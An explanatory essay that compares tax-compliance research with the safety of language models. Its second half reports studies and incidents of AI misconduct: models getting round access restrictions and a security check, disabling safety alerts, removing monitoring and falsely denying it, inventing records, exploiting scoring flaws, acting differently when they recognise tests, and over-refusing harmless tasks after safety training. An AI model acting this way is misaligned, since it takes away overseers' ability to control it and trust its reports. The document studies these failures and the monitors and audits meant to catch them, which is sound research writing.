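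Extending reporting also requires enough officials to follow up on the discrepancies it reveals. A computer can find a million of them overnight, but taxpayers will soon learn if nothing happens to those who ignore the discrepancies. Carrillo and colleagues argue that reports and traditional audits work best together, because reports let an authority concentrate its auditors on the items that nobody reports. The Norwegian inspections suggest that the same staff could also check the payers. Each visit was short and cheap compared with a full audit, and could correct the reports about several workers at once.

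To find out whether evasion has fallen or only moved, an authority has to measure the total tax people pay as well as the item it has started to check. In Ecuador, firms that raised their reported revenue in response to notices that stated a figure declared 93% of the missing amount. An official who checked only reported revenue would have considered the notices a great success with those firms.

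## How many people pay when nothing is checked

Kleven and colleagues concluded from the Danish audits that people pay because they are unable to cheat, but the audits are a poor test of how many people would be willing to cheat. Every Danish taxpayer faced some risk of detection, even on a cash fee, and auditors missed an unknown amount of evasion. A small church tax in Bavaria allowed a better test because nobody enforced it and researchers could see exactly what each person owed.

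### A church tax without enforcement

Members of the Protestant and Catholic churches in Germany must by law pay church tax. State tax offices collect most of it, but in some parts of the country Protestant church districts collect a much smaller local tax themselves. *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2014) studied this local tax in a large metropolitan area.

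Each May the church sends its members a letter asking them to calculate what they owe based on their income and to transfer the money by September. The tax rises with income from €5 to €100 a year. Members don't file a return, so they can evade the tax by ignoring the letter. The church has the right to compare payments with the state's income tax records, which would reveal every underpayment, but before the experiment it had never done so.

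The researchers used those records to calculate what each person owed. The church tax depends on the income a person declared to the state, so they did not have to estimate what auditors might have missed. They could also identify people who paid too much, because the church encourages overpayments and treats them as donations.

In 2012, 2,532 people in the study received the church's usual letter:

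- 72.8% paid nothing
- 6.4% paid less than they owed
- 11.5% paid exactly what they owed
- 9.3% paid more

About 21% paid at least the full amount. Judging by the tax brackets, the average person in the study owed about €38, but those who got the usual letter paid about €10 on average, including donations. The true share of willing payers may be slightly higher, because the researchers left out priests, church staff and a few especially generous donors.

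Some of those who paid might have wrongly believed that the church checked. To test this, the church sent another group a letter saying that nobody verified members' own assessments of their income. These people were no less likely to pay in full than people who received the same letter without that statement. Fear of a check therefore explains very little of the 21%.

More than half of the full payers paid exactly the legal amount, and few people paid just above or below it. Dwenger and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a sense of duty to obey the law. They argue that people who simply enjoyed supporting their parish would have no reason to stop at the legal amount, so their payments should be spread more smoothly. People who felt guilty about underpaying should avoid sums just below it and sometimes pay a little extra to be safe. However, people who just wanted to donate something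 might also pay the legal amount, because the tax table gives them a convenient figure. In the published article, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2016) claim only that duty may account for a significant part of the voluntary compliance.

### Threats, rewards and a clearer letter

The researchers randomly assigned other members to different versions of the letter. The table shows how the letters affected people who had underpaid in 2011, the year before the experiment. In each cell, the first figure is for the comparison letter and the second is for the new one.

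| New letter | Comparison letter | People who paid more than their earlier average | Share of tax unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter, with the deadline and tax table on the front | Usual letter | 6.1% → 10.1% | 92.3% → 89.2% |
| Says that nobody checks | Shorter letter | 10.5% → 9.3% | 88.7% → 90.0% |
| Announces checks on 10%, 20% or 50% of members | Says that nobody checks | 9.0% → 11.7% | 90.4% → 87.9% |
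| Offers a reward | Shorter letter | 10.5% → 8.9% | 88.7% → 89.8% |

The clearer letter raised compliance about as much as the threat of a check did. Some people who paid nothing had therefore probably overlooked or misunderstood the tax, so the 79% who underpaid should not all be counted as deliberate cheats. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports in its summary *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany* that the church district later adopted a simpler letter.

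The threat had no significant effect on people who had paid in full the year before, which is consistent with their not paying out of fear. It made underpayers pay slightly more, but they still withheld almost 88% of what they owed. A self-interested person has little reason to react to these letters. In the model with a fixed chance of detection, a 50% chance deters evasion only if the penalty is at least as large as the unpaid tax, and a 10% chance only if it is at least nine times as large. The church carried out the checks but charged no penalties, and members had no experience to help them guess what the penalty might be. They reacted about as much to a 10% chance as to a 50% chance, so they were probably responding to the warning rather than the stated probability.

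In another letter, the church announced that it would check half of the people who paid €10 or less, and nobody who paid more. Among people who had underpaid before, the share who paid more than €10 rose from 8.4% to 11.9%, and the extra payments clustered just above the limit. Someone who owed €100 could rule out a check by paying €15. This letter brought in at least as much money as the threat to check half of all members, but it also showed people how little they had to pay to avoid being checked.

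The rewards were a chance to win €250 or €1,000, a chance to be thanked by name in local newspapers, or both. They made people who had previously underpaid slightly less likely to pay, and made people who had overpaid the year before more likely to increase their donations. Dwenger and colleagues suggest that a reward makes the tax look voluntary, which encourages donors and gives everyone else an excuse not to pay. Underpayers far outnumbered donors, so an average over everybody would have hidden the donors' response.

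### Reporting in a laboratory market

The church experiment shows what people do without checks, but it did not vary whether a third party reports. *Bearing the burden* (Kotakorpi, Nurminen and colleagues, 2024) varied this in a laboratory in Finland with 300 participants, most of them students. In each session, five sellers and five buyers traded an imaginary good over 25 rounds. In some sessions there was no tax or no way to evade it. In the rest, sellers owed 40 units of experimental money for each sale and declared their own sales.

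An audit uncovered every hidden sale, and the seller had to pay the tax plus a fine of 40 units on each. When only sellers reported, the chance of an audit was 10%. In other sessions, buyers could also report what they had bought, either for free or for a fee of 10 units. If a seller declared fewer sales than the buyers had reported, the chance of an audit rose to 80%.

| Who could report | Sales declared by sellers | Purchases reported by buyers |
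|---|---|---|
| Sellers only | 28% | – |
| Sellers, and buyers for a fee | 64% | 43% |
| Sellers, and buyers for free | 88% | 81% |

These figures cover rounds 11 to 25, after participants had had time to learn. The sellers' figures are percentages of sales, although the paper's abstract describes them as percentages of truthful sellers. A seller who sold four units and declared one would count towards the 28% without being honest.

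When only sellers reported, hiding a sale saved 40 units and cost an average of 8, so someone who cared only about average earnings would have declared nothing. Kotakorpi and colleagues think that many participants disliked lying, some more than others. They cite a closely related experiment by Doerrenberg and Duncan in which sellers declared only about 7% of their sales, so the 28% is not a stable measure of how honest people are.

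Buyers earned nothing by reporting, yet they reported 43% of their purchases even when they had to pay to do so. Their reports made cheating risky for sellers. A seller who made one sale and hid it faced a 67% chance of an audit when buyers reported for free and 40% when they paid. Because the fine equalled the tax, hiding that sale was profitable only if the chance of an audit was below 50%. Self-interest can therefore explain most of the rise from 28% to 88%. But with free reporting, 78% of sellers' declarations were completely truthful, whereas self-interest alone would have led to about 40%.

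In the laboratory, the researchers could assign each group a reporting rule at random while keeping the good and the tax the same. They also saw every sale, so they could detect all evasion.

The experiment left out much of what affects evasion outside the laboratory. Participants earned an average of €10, half of it for turning up, and broke no law by cheating. They were anonymous and could not talk to each other, so a buyer and a seller could not agree on a cash price and share the tax saved, as a hairdresser and an employee can. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reporting deters evasion than of how well reporting would work between people who know each other.

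### Tax morale and appeals to it

The usual argument for tax morale starts from how much tax people pay. *From the Lab to the Field* (2016), a review of tax experiments, accepts that withholding leaves most employees no choice, but argues that compliance is too high to result from coercion alone, since most countries cannot audit many taxpayers. High compliance is weak evidence for tax morale where employers and other third parties report most income. The Bavarians who paid a tax that nobody enforced are much better evidence.

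The church experiment also tested letters meant to strengthen tax morale. One letter told members that the tax funded the work of their own parish, which it named, and another that payers had given an average of €31 the year before. In an appendix to the published article, Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues (2015) report that neither letter had much effect on underpayers, though they found weak evidence that donors paid more. An earlier trial in Minnesota also found little effect.

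Moral appeals have worked better in other trials. A British trial found that messages about moral duty and what other people do led taxpayers to pay sooner. Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) tested letters to small firms in a middle-income country where evasion of payroll tax is common. Some letters described the public services that taxes fund, and others gave the firm's chance of an audit as 1%, 10%, 40% or 60%. Both kinds of letter significantly improved compliance, but a high audit probability raised 50% more additional revenue than the moral appeals. The appeals may have worked there partly because small firms that run their own payroll have more room to change what they declare than most employees do.

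The trials measure how much a letter can change tax morale, so a failed appeal does not show that tax morale is rare. People with a strong sense of duty may already be paying in full, in which case a letter cannot make them pay more. People without that sense of duty may not acquire it from a single letter. Dwenger and colleagues cite *Tax Morale*, a 2014 review by the economists Luttmer and Singhal, for the point that people form their views of public services over a lifetime.

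Some economists also worry that threats weaken tax morale. Someone who pays partly to prove their honesty, to themselves or to others, may see less point in paying once everyone has to. The church's threats did not have this effect on people who already paid. But in another experiment with a German church levy, Boyer, Dwenger and Rincke (2016) found that telling people about their legal obligation reduced the motivation to give among those who had little to begin with. It made no difference to strongly motivated people.

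### Unwilling or unable?

Only a minority paid the church tax in full, while about 70% of Danes with self-reported income needed no correction after an audit. The church tax figure probably understates how honest people are about other taxes. The amounts were small, and the church had tolerated non-payment for years. Evading the tax also required no false statement, and a person who threw away the church's letter might still be unwilling to lie on an income tax return.

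The Danish figure probably overstates honesty, because auditors missed some evasion and some fees leave a record. Many people also had so little self-reported income that they would have gained little by cheating. The share who would declare a substantial, untraceable income in full could be between the two figures or outside them. That share may also vary by tax within the same population, since a person may feel a duty to pay one tax and not another.

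High compliance on income that payers report can't settle the matter. Let h be the share of people who would comply without any check, and c the share of everyone else whom the check stops from cheating. The share who comply is then

C = h + (1 − h)c

Without a check, c is zero and C equals h, which is why the church tax is informative. If a check stops 99% of would-be cheats, compliance is 99.2% when 20% of people are honest and 99.7% when 70% are. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in measuring compliance would then change the estimate of h by ten percentage points, even if c were known exactly, which in practice it never is.

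Kleven and colleagues therefore have good evidence that employer reporting would keep Danish wage earners compliant even if many were willing to cheat, but no evidence that many are. Danish employees declare almost all of their salaries when employers report them, and that rate would be much the same whether a fifth of employees or nearly all of them would still declare their full pay without the reporting.

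## How language models behave outside the situations they were trained and tested on

Unlike a tax authority, researchers who study language models can train a bad habit into a model, try to train it out again, and then test the same model in as many situations as they like. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave safety training on chat-like prompts to a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model then behaved well in chat tests but kept misbehaving when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions.

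In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of split in a series of experiments. The experiments are small and artificial, but they show which details of a prompt bring the bad behaviour back.

### Bad behaviour that standard tests miss

The experiments build on a 2025 discovery called emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Developers have since tried several remedies, such as diluting the bad examples with good ones. These seem to work when testers ask the usual questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?"

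In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest normal dishes without fish. The trained model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed the questions so that the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were harmful. When the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

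In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the standard questions both as usual and with an instruction to format the answer as Python code. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, usual test | GPT-4o, code format | GPT-4.1, usual test | GPT-4.1, code format |
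|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The usual test consists of eight questions, each asked 100 times. If GPT-4o were trained on 20% insecure code, a tester would see at most three bad answers among the 800, compared with about 178 in the code format. Even models trained on 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers in that format.

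A tester who doesn't know the cue could easily miss the problem. Suppose a model gives bad answers to 22.3% of the prompts that contain a certain cue and to no others, and that one prompt in 1,000 contains it. The model then gives a bad answer about once in 4,500 prompts. A tester who tried 800 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use would have about an 84% chance of seeing no bad answers.

A developer who discovers the problem late might try to fix the model with more training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the usual test, but even after 10,000 examples they gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled coding tasks.

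They also tested inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training its commercial models. The trainer adds a statement to the bad examples to make the behaviour acceptable, for instance that cheating is allowed on this task, so that the model does not learn to misbehave in general. This worked on the usual test, but the added statement then became a cue for misbehaviour, as did harmless statements of a similar form, including some that meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

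Dubiński and colleagues had chosen the bad training data, so they knew which cues to try. Their results do not show how often such cues occur in real use. The remedies often made misbehaviour rarer even when the cue was present. Still, a developer who had relied on the usual test would have released several of these models as safe.

### Why narrow training spreads

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked inside models to find out why training on one kind of bad answer affects many other kinds of answer. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct advice in the same fields had no such effect.

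As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers. Wang and colleagues used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break these lists into about 2.1 million components, many of which correspond to ideas that people can recognize. They picked out 1,000 components that had become more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened each one. Ten had a large influence on misbehaviour. The most influential corresponded to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

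On this account, the wrong car advice made the model more likely to answer like a malicious character, which it had already learned to imitate from ordinary text. Such a character gives bad advice about everything, so the model recommended bank robbery even though the car advice had not taught it to do so.

Good training might spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples, which did not have to be about ethics or safety, were enough to suppress all the misalignment they could measure in a model trained on insecure code. But they measured misalignment with 44 standard prompts. The models that Dubiński and colleagues repaired with 10,000 examples could pass a similar test, yet still misbehaved when prompts resembled code. Wang and colleagues' 200 examples probably would not have removed that misbehaviour either.

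How far the effects of bad training spread also depends on what the model learns from. Wang and colleagues found more deception and more sabotage of oversight in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but no broad malice. Deception and sabotage are arguably more worrying than a suggestion to rob a bank because they are harder to notice.

### Safety training for agents

An agent can do harm while carrying out a legitimate request. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. The agent should find out the right dose or ask, since refusing would not help anyone. One small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's records.

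This task comes from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model plays the agent and another simulates its tools. A third model scores the agent from 0 to 3 on safety, and separately on helpfulness. Plaut expected existing models to start out safe, because their developers had given them safety training, and to become less safe when he trained them to be more helpful.

But the models were not safe to begin with. Plaut tested 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, counting different versions of the same model separately. All of them did poorly, usually because they acted at the first opportunity instead of looking for missing information. One of the two models Plaut used as scorers gave them between 1.23 and 1.80 for safety, compared with 1.77 for GPT-4.1 and 2.62 for GPT-5. Plaut suggests that the developers' safety training may not carry over to complex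 work with tools. GPT-5's higher score shows that models can do better, but the improvement could come from better safety training or greater general ability.

Plaut then gave four of the open-weight models safety training of his own. He showed each model pairs of attempts at the same task and trained it to prefer the safer one. He used half of the tasks for training and kept the other half for testing. Afterwards he trained the models again in the same way, this time to prefer the more helpful attempt. To measure how much of the safety training survived, he calculated

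persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

If a model scored 2.5 after safety training alone, 1.5 after helpfulness training alone and 2.34 after both, the persistence would be (2.34 − 1.5)/(2.5 − 1.5), or 84%. The four models did average 84%. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, and the values above 100% are probably due to chance. When Plaut reversed the order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived the safety training.

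This result is more encouraging than those of earlier studies of chat, in which further training easily removed a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, sometimes even when the new training data were harmless. But Plaut's test tasks came from the same collection as his training tasks, so he showed that safety training carries over to new tasks of a similar kind, and did not test unfamiliar kinds. He also used one training method and relatively small models, and he could not rule out that his helpfulness training was too weak to undo the safety training.

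Across all the training methods Plaut used, the safer models were less helpful. An agent could have scored well on both safety and helpfulness by gathering information before acting, and the training data included examples of this. None of the trained models did this consistently, even when he rewarded safety and helpfulness together.

In 2025, Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models on written principles that forbade covert actions. In tests unlike those used in training, covert actions became rarer but did not disappear. The models often recognised that they were being tested, so it was unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

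### Harmless instructions that lead to unsafe actions

An agent's behaviour can change without further training. Many agents use skills, which are written instructions for a type of task, such as uploading a file or completing an online purchase. The agent looks up the relevant skills and adds them to its prompt. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless skills make agents more likely to act on harmful requests.

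The researchers gave five fairly small models the same requests with and without skills. Half the requests were harmless and half were harmful. They wrote or collected the skills without using any harmful requests, and the skills contained no harmful instructions. The table gives averages for the five models.

| Benchmark | Harmless tasks completed, without and with skills | Harmful requests that led to an unsafe action, without and with skills |
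|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench (simulated household tasks) | 64.1% → 71.5% | 55.2% → 70.9% |
| AgentHarm (tasks with online tools) | 64.6% → 75.4% | 24.7% → 30.9% |
| LPS-Bench (longer tasks on a computer) | 32.3% → 45.0% | 49.5% → 58.5% |

Overall, skills raised both the completion of harmless tasks and the rate of unsafe actions by 10.3 percentage points. Unsafe actions became more common with every model on every benchmark. In one case, an agent without skills refused to put a mobile phone in a microwave. With general instructions for using household objects, it put the phone in and switched the microwave on, even though it had noted the danger.

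Only skills relevant to the request made the agents less safe, so longer prompts do not explain the increase. The average rate of unsafe actions was 43.1% with no skills, 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 53.4% with skills that matched the request. When Zhang and colleagues removed the step-by-step part of the skills in tests on one model, its rate of unsafe actions fell by 8 to 19 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

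Part of the increase may have come from agents becoming more capable without becoming more willing to comply. An agent counted as safe if it refused a harmful request or if it tried to comply but failed to carry out any unsafe action, and skills help an agent carry out actions of every kind. The microwave case shows that refusals can disappear too, but the average doesn't separate the two effects.

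Tests that check only whether the agent finished the harmful task would have missed many of the unsafe actions. In a comparison of matched runs, skills made 50 of 151 safe runs unsafe, but only 11 of 165 unsafe runs safe. In 24 of the 50 runs that became unsafe, the agent did something unsafe but never completed the harmful task.

Zhang and colleagues also put the skills through 100 rounds of revision, keeping the versions that worked best on harmless tasks. They did not select for unsafe behaviour or measure it during the revisions. Success on harmless tasks rose by another 9.6 points on average, and unsafe actions rose by 4.9 points.

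A separate program that checked each action before the agent carried it out helped a good deal. With Qwen3-30B, one of the five models, the checker reduced unsafe actions from 86.7% to 44.0% on the household tasks, from 30.7% to 6.9% on AgentHarm and from 66.2% to 20.0% on LPS-Bench. With the checker, the agent completed fewer harmless tasks than with skills alone, but still more than without skills.

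#### Whether training can make agents safe at all

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that safety training is the wrong tool for agents. They distinguish harmful text from harmful actions. Instructions for making a poison are dangerous whoever reads them, so a model can learn to recognize and withhold them. But the same command to delete a user's account may be routine or disastrous, depending on whether the person in charge authorized it. They conclude that training can teach a model only to react to suspicious wording, and that a separate system with a record of the agent's permissions should check each action.

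In experiments, models trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. Yet when hidden instructions presented deleting an account as a quality test, one trained model followed them 78% of the time, while the original model refused.

These are good examples of models learning the wrong lesson from safety training, but they do not show that all such training must fail. Plaut's models had no record of their permissions either, yet they learned to ask for a missing dose in tasks they had not been trained on. An agent that lacks information can therefore still learn to notice the gap and ask. Li and Zhao's case for outside checks is easier to accept. Zhang and colleagues' results support it, although their checker still let many unsafe actions through.

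### Whether models behave differently in tests

All of these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's awareness that it is being tested, puts this in doubt. OpenAI found that o3 and later models came to reason more often about how a task is graded or supervised, which it calls metagaming, during training meant to improve their abilities. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

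In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published a comparison that found models behaved worse when they recognized a test, the opposite of what most people would expect. The figures below come from a news report on the study, Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

Hsu and Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings they came across while working, both in a test and in similar situations in anonymized records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning included references to being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

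The researchers think the result depends on how a model interprets the test. A model respected warnings 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the test as one about respecting them, but only 22.8% of the time when it interpreted the test as one of resistance to malicious instructions. Presumably a model that expects malicious instructions is more likely to treat a genuine warning as one of them and ignore it.

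The models were not randomly assigned to guess right or wrong, so the difference between 61.3% and 22.8% may partly reflect how confusing each case was. The test cases also matched real ones only approximately. Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge this and the small number of models. Even so, with a gap of up to 37 points, the raw test score is a poor estimate of how often a model follows warnings in use.

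The scores were still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) reports that models with better scores on the test also tended to do better in real use. A developer could therefore use such a test to choose the safer of two models while having little idea how safe either one is.

Newer models seem to recognize tests more often. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card, OpenAI's report on its testing of the two models. According to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

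thezvi argues that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. This would follow if recognizing a test always made a model behave better. The study of warnings shows that it can also make a model do worse, so nobody can tell from the scores alone which way they are wrong. It's also hard to measure the awareness itself. Researchers mostly look for it in the reasoning that a model writes down, and a model might react to signs of a test without writing anything about them. thezvi thinks GPT-6 Astra already did so.

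OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for models to recognize by building them from real conversations. It removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. If the task involves tools, another language model simulates their output based on records of the original session. But the simulated output sometimes contains inconsistencies, and a capable model can tell from them that the situation is artificial. OpenAI also warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may not seem realistic to the next.

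### Failures that developers found in use

The most direct evidence about untested situations comes from what models do once people start using them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a single problem for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. After testing the model, OpenAI gave some of its staff access and monitored what the model did. It misbehaved in ways the tests had not revealed.

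In one case, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the project's own instructions asked participants to submit results on a public website. The model spent an hour finding a way around OpenAI's restrictions on its access to the outside world, then published its work on the site. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, and when a security check stopped it, it found a way past the check. It openly described what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

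Earlier models had usually stopped when they met such a barrier. In the first case, they had also failed to find a way to publish their results and had given up. Their good record was partly due to a lack of persistence, so we can't infer much from it about how a more persistent model will behave. OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked for shorter periods, and many of the new model's steps looked acceptable when examined one at a time.

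OpenAI withdrew access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that the model tended to lose track of its instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It then added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI reran some of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempts to get round the safeguards.

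According to OpenAI, models that did better on the tests built from incidents also behaved more safely in use. This is evidence that safety training can carry over from tests to real work when the tests closely resemble that work. But OpenAI gives no rates, and it added the monitor at about the same time as the training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the monitor. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its model is safe to use, though it did publish failures that it could have kept quiet.

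Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two more failures, both from OpenAI's internal programming work in October 2026. In the first, an employee told an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol not to send any messages about its task. The agent took this to include the automatic alerts to the security team and turned them off. Three days later, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring system while moving a program, then falsely told the user that it had not.

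The first agent may have followed an instruction too literally, which would be a failure of understanding more than of honesty. The second is harder to excuse because of the false report. We cannot estimate from two incidents how often such things happen without knowing how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. But OpenAI had already released both models to the public, so they had passed whatever tests it required.

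In September 2026, test results also led OpenAI to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for the following month. Engadget reports that the model had shown more deception in internal tests than earlier ones. Tests can therefore find serious problems even in models that are good at recognizing when they are being tested, because a model that recognizes a test does not necessarily behave well in it.

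#### Anthropic's assessments

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", saying that incidents during tests of the models' hacking abilities had made it more uncertain. Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for its next models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agreed with that rating for Mythos 5.2 but disputed another of the company's risk judgments.

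Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that a single model's safety can vary from one kind of test to another. On standard safety tests, Opus 5.5 was broadly comparable to its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and covert influence campaigns. When it worked as an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran the agent tests without the extra safeguards it uses commercially, so users may see fewer of these failures. Still, the results for ordinary conversations would not have led a reader to expect the drop in refusals.

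### Searching for failures, and checks by outsiders

Rare failures may take a very long time to appear in ordinary use, and some are too dangerous to wait for. Two models are also hard to compare if people have used them for different tasks. OpenAI therefore gives agents a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which another model misbehaves. An agent changes the task or its surroundings, watches how the model responds, and tries something else.

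These searches found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were delaying them, and invented records to replace missing ones without telling the user. The searches cannot show how common such failures are, because the agents deliberately look for unusual situations. OpenAI turns the failures it confirms into fixed tests for later models.

Independent tests have found large differences between developers' models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a model-testing company that measured how often models exploited a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Building a capable model clearly does not automatically produce good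 behaviour. The figures don't show how much of the difference is due to safety training, or whether the models with the lowest rates would do as well if the flaw did not look like part of a test.

Outsiders usually see much less of a model than its developer does. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations some of the internal resources its own researchers have. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but objects that the arrangement falls short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

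One of the four is Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, by assessing four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for undermining its control.
- Demanding tests do not provoke models into trying to.
- Models have not tried to during internal use.
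- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect this.

The claims cover training and internal use as well as tests, so Apollo can look for evidence beyond test scores. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it could not assess.

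## Where the comparison between taxpayers and trained models holds and where it fails

Some language models behave well on the usual tests and badly elsewhere, much as Danes declare their salaries but leave out their lecture fees, though the two patterns can have different causes. Searches found no author who compares safety training with third-party reporting of income, so the comparison is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how closely the two cases match.

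### Matching the parts

| Taxpayers | Language models | Where the match is poor |
|---|---|---|
| A payer's report | The training signal, which scores the model's behaviour | An employer knows the true wage, but a scorer may see only how good an answer looks |
| Income that only the taxpayer reports | Behaviour in situations that nobody scores or tests | Taxpayers know which income this is, but a model may not know which situations these are |
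| A random audit | A random sample of real use that someone examines afterwards | Privacy may limit how much of the record an examiner can see |
| A letter announcing an audit | A prompt saying that someone is monitoring the model | A model may treat the prompt as a sign of a test |

A payer's report is useful because it doesn't depend on the taxpayer's word. A training signal often lacks this independence. The blog post *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* points out that the usual reward depends only on what a model visibly does and on the state of the world. If a model leaves a task half finished but describes it as complete, a scorer who relies on the description will reward it. The scorer is then like a tax authority that accepts a company's statement from its owner.

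A bad score can also do more harm than a missing one. When a tax authority receives no report about a fee, it only fails to discourage evasion, but a scorer who prefers a convincing false answer to an honest "I don't know" teaches the model to mislead people. Tax enforcement has no real equivalent of this.

Tests before release are a poor counterpart to random audits because a model may recognize a test, whereas the Danish taxpayers did not know about the audit when they filed. Sampling a model's real use is closer to a random audit. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends that some audits of AI agents be random, so that agents don't learn to behave well only when they predict scrutiny.

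The closest published argument starts from crime in general. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply this to a pair of models: a solver that answers questions and an auditor that may check the answers. Let Ω be what the solver gains by misbehaving and p the chance of a check. The solver receives r_A unless the auditor catches it misbehaving, in which case it receives the lower amount r_M. Good behaviour then pays when

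p(r_A − r_M) > Ω

For a taxpayer, Ω is the tax saved, and r_A − r_M is that tax plus the penalty. Dividing Ω by r_A − r_M gives 1/(1 + θ), the same break-even chance of detection as in the economic model of evasion.

The auditor in this model also needs an incentive to check. When nearly every answer is good, the effort of checking outweighs the benefit of finding the few bad ones, so the auditor stops and misbehaviour becomes worthwhile again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards of both the auditor and the model it checks during training. In an experiment with a small model, this reduced hallucinations (plausible but wrong answers) on programming tasks by up to 52%.

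That result shows that the mathematics of deterrence can help people design training, but not that a trained model weighs risks as a tax evader does. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, and they don't assume that the model reasons about rewards.

### How the average can change when behaviour does not

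Third parties had reported about 92% of the positive income that Danes declared. The evasion rate was 0.23% on that income and 17.1% on the other 8%, so the average was

0.92 × 0.23% + 0.08 × 17.1% ≈ 1.6%

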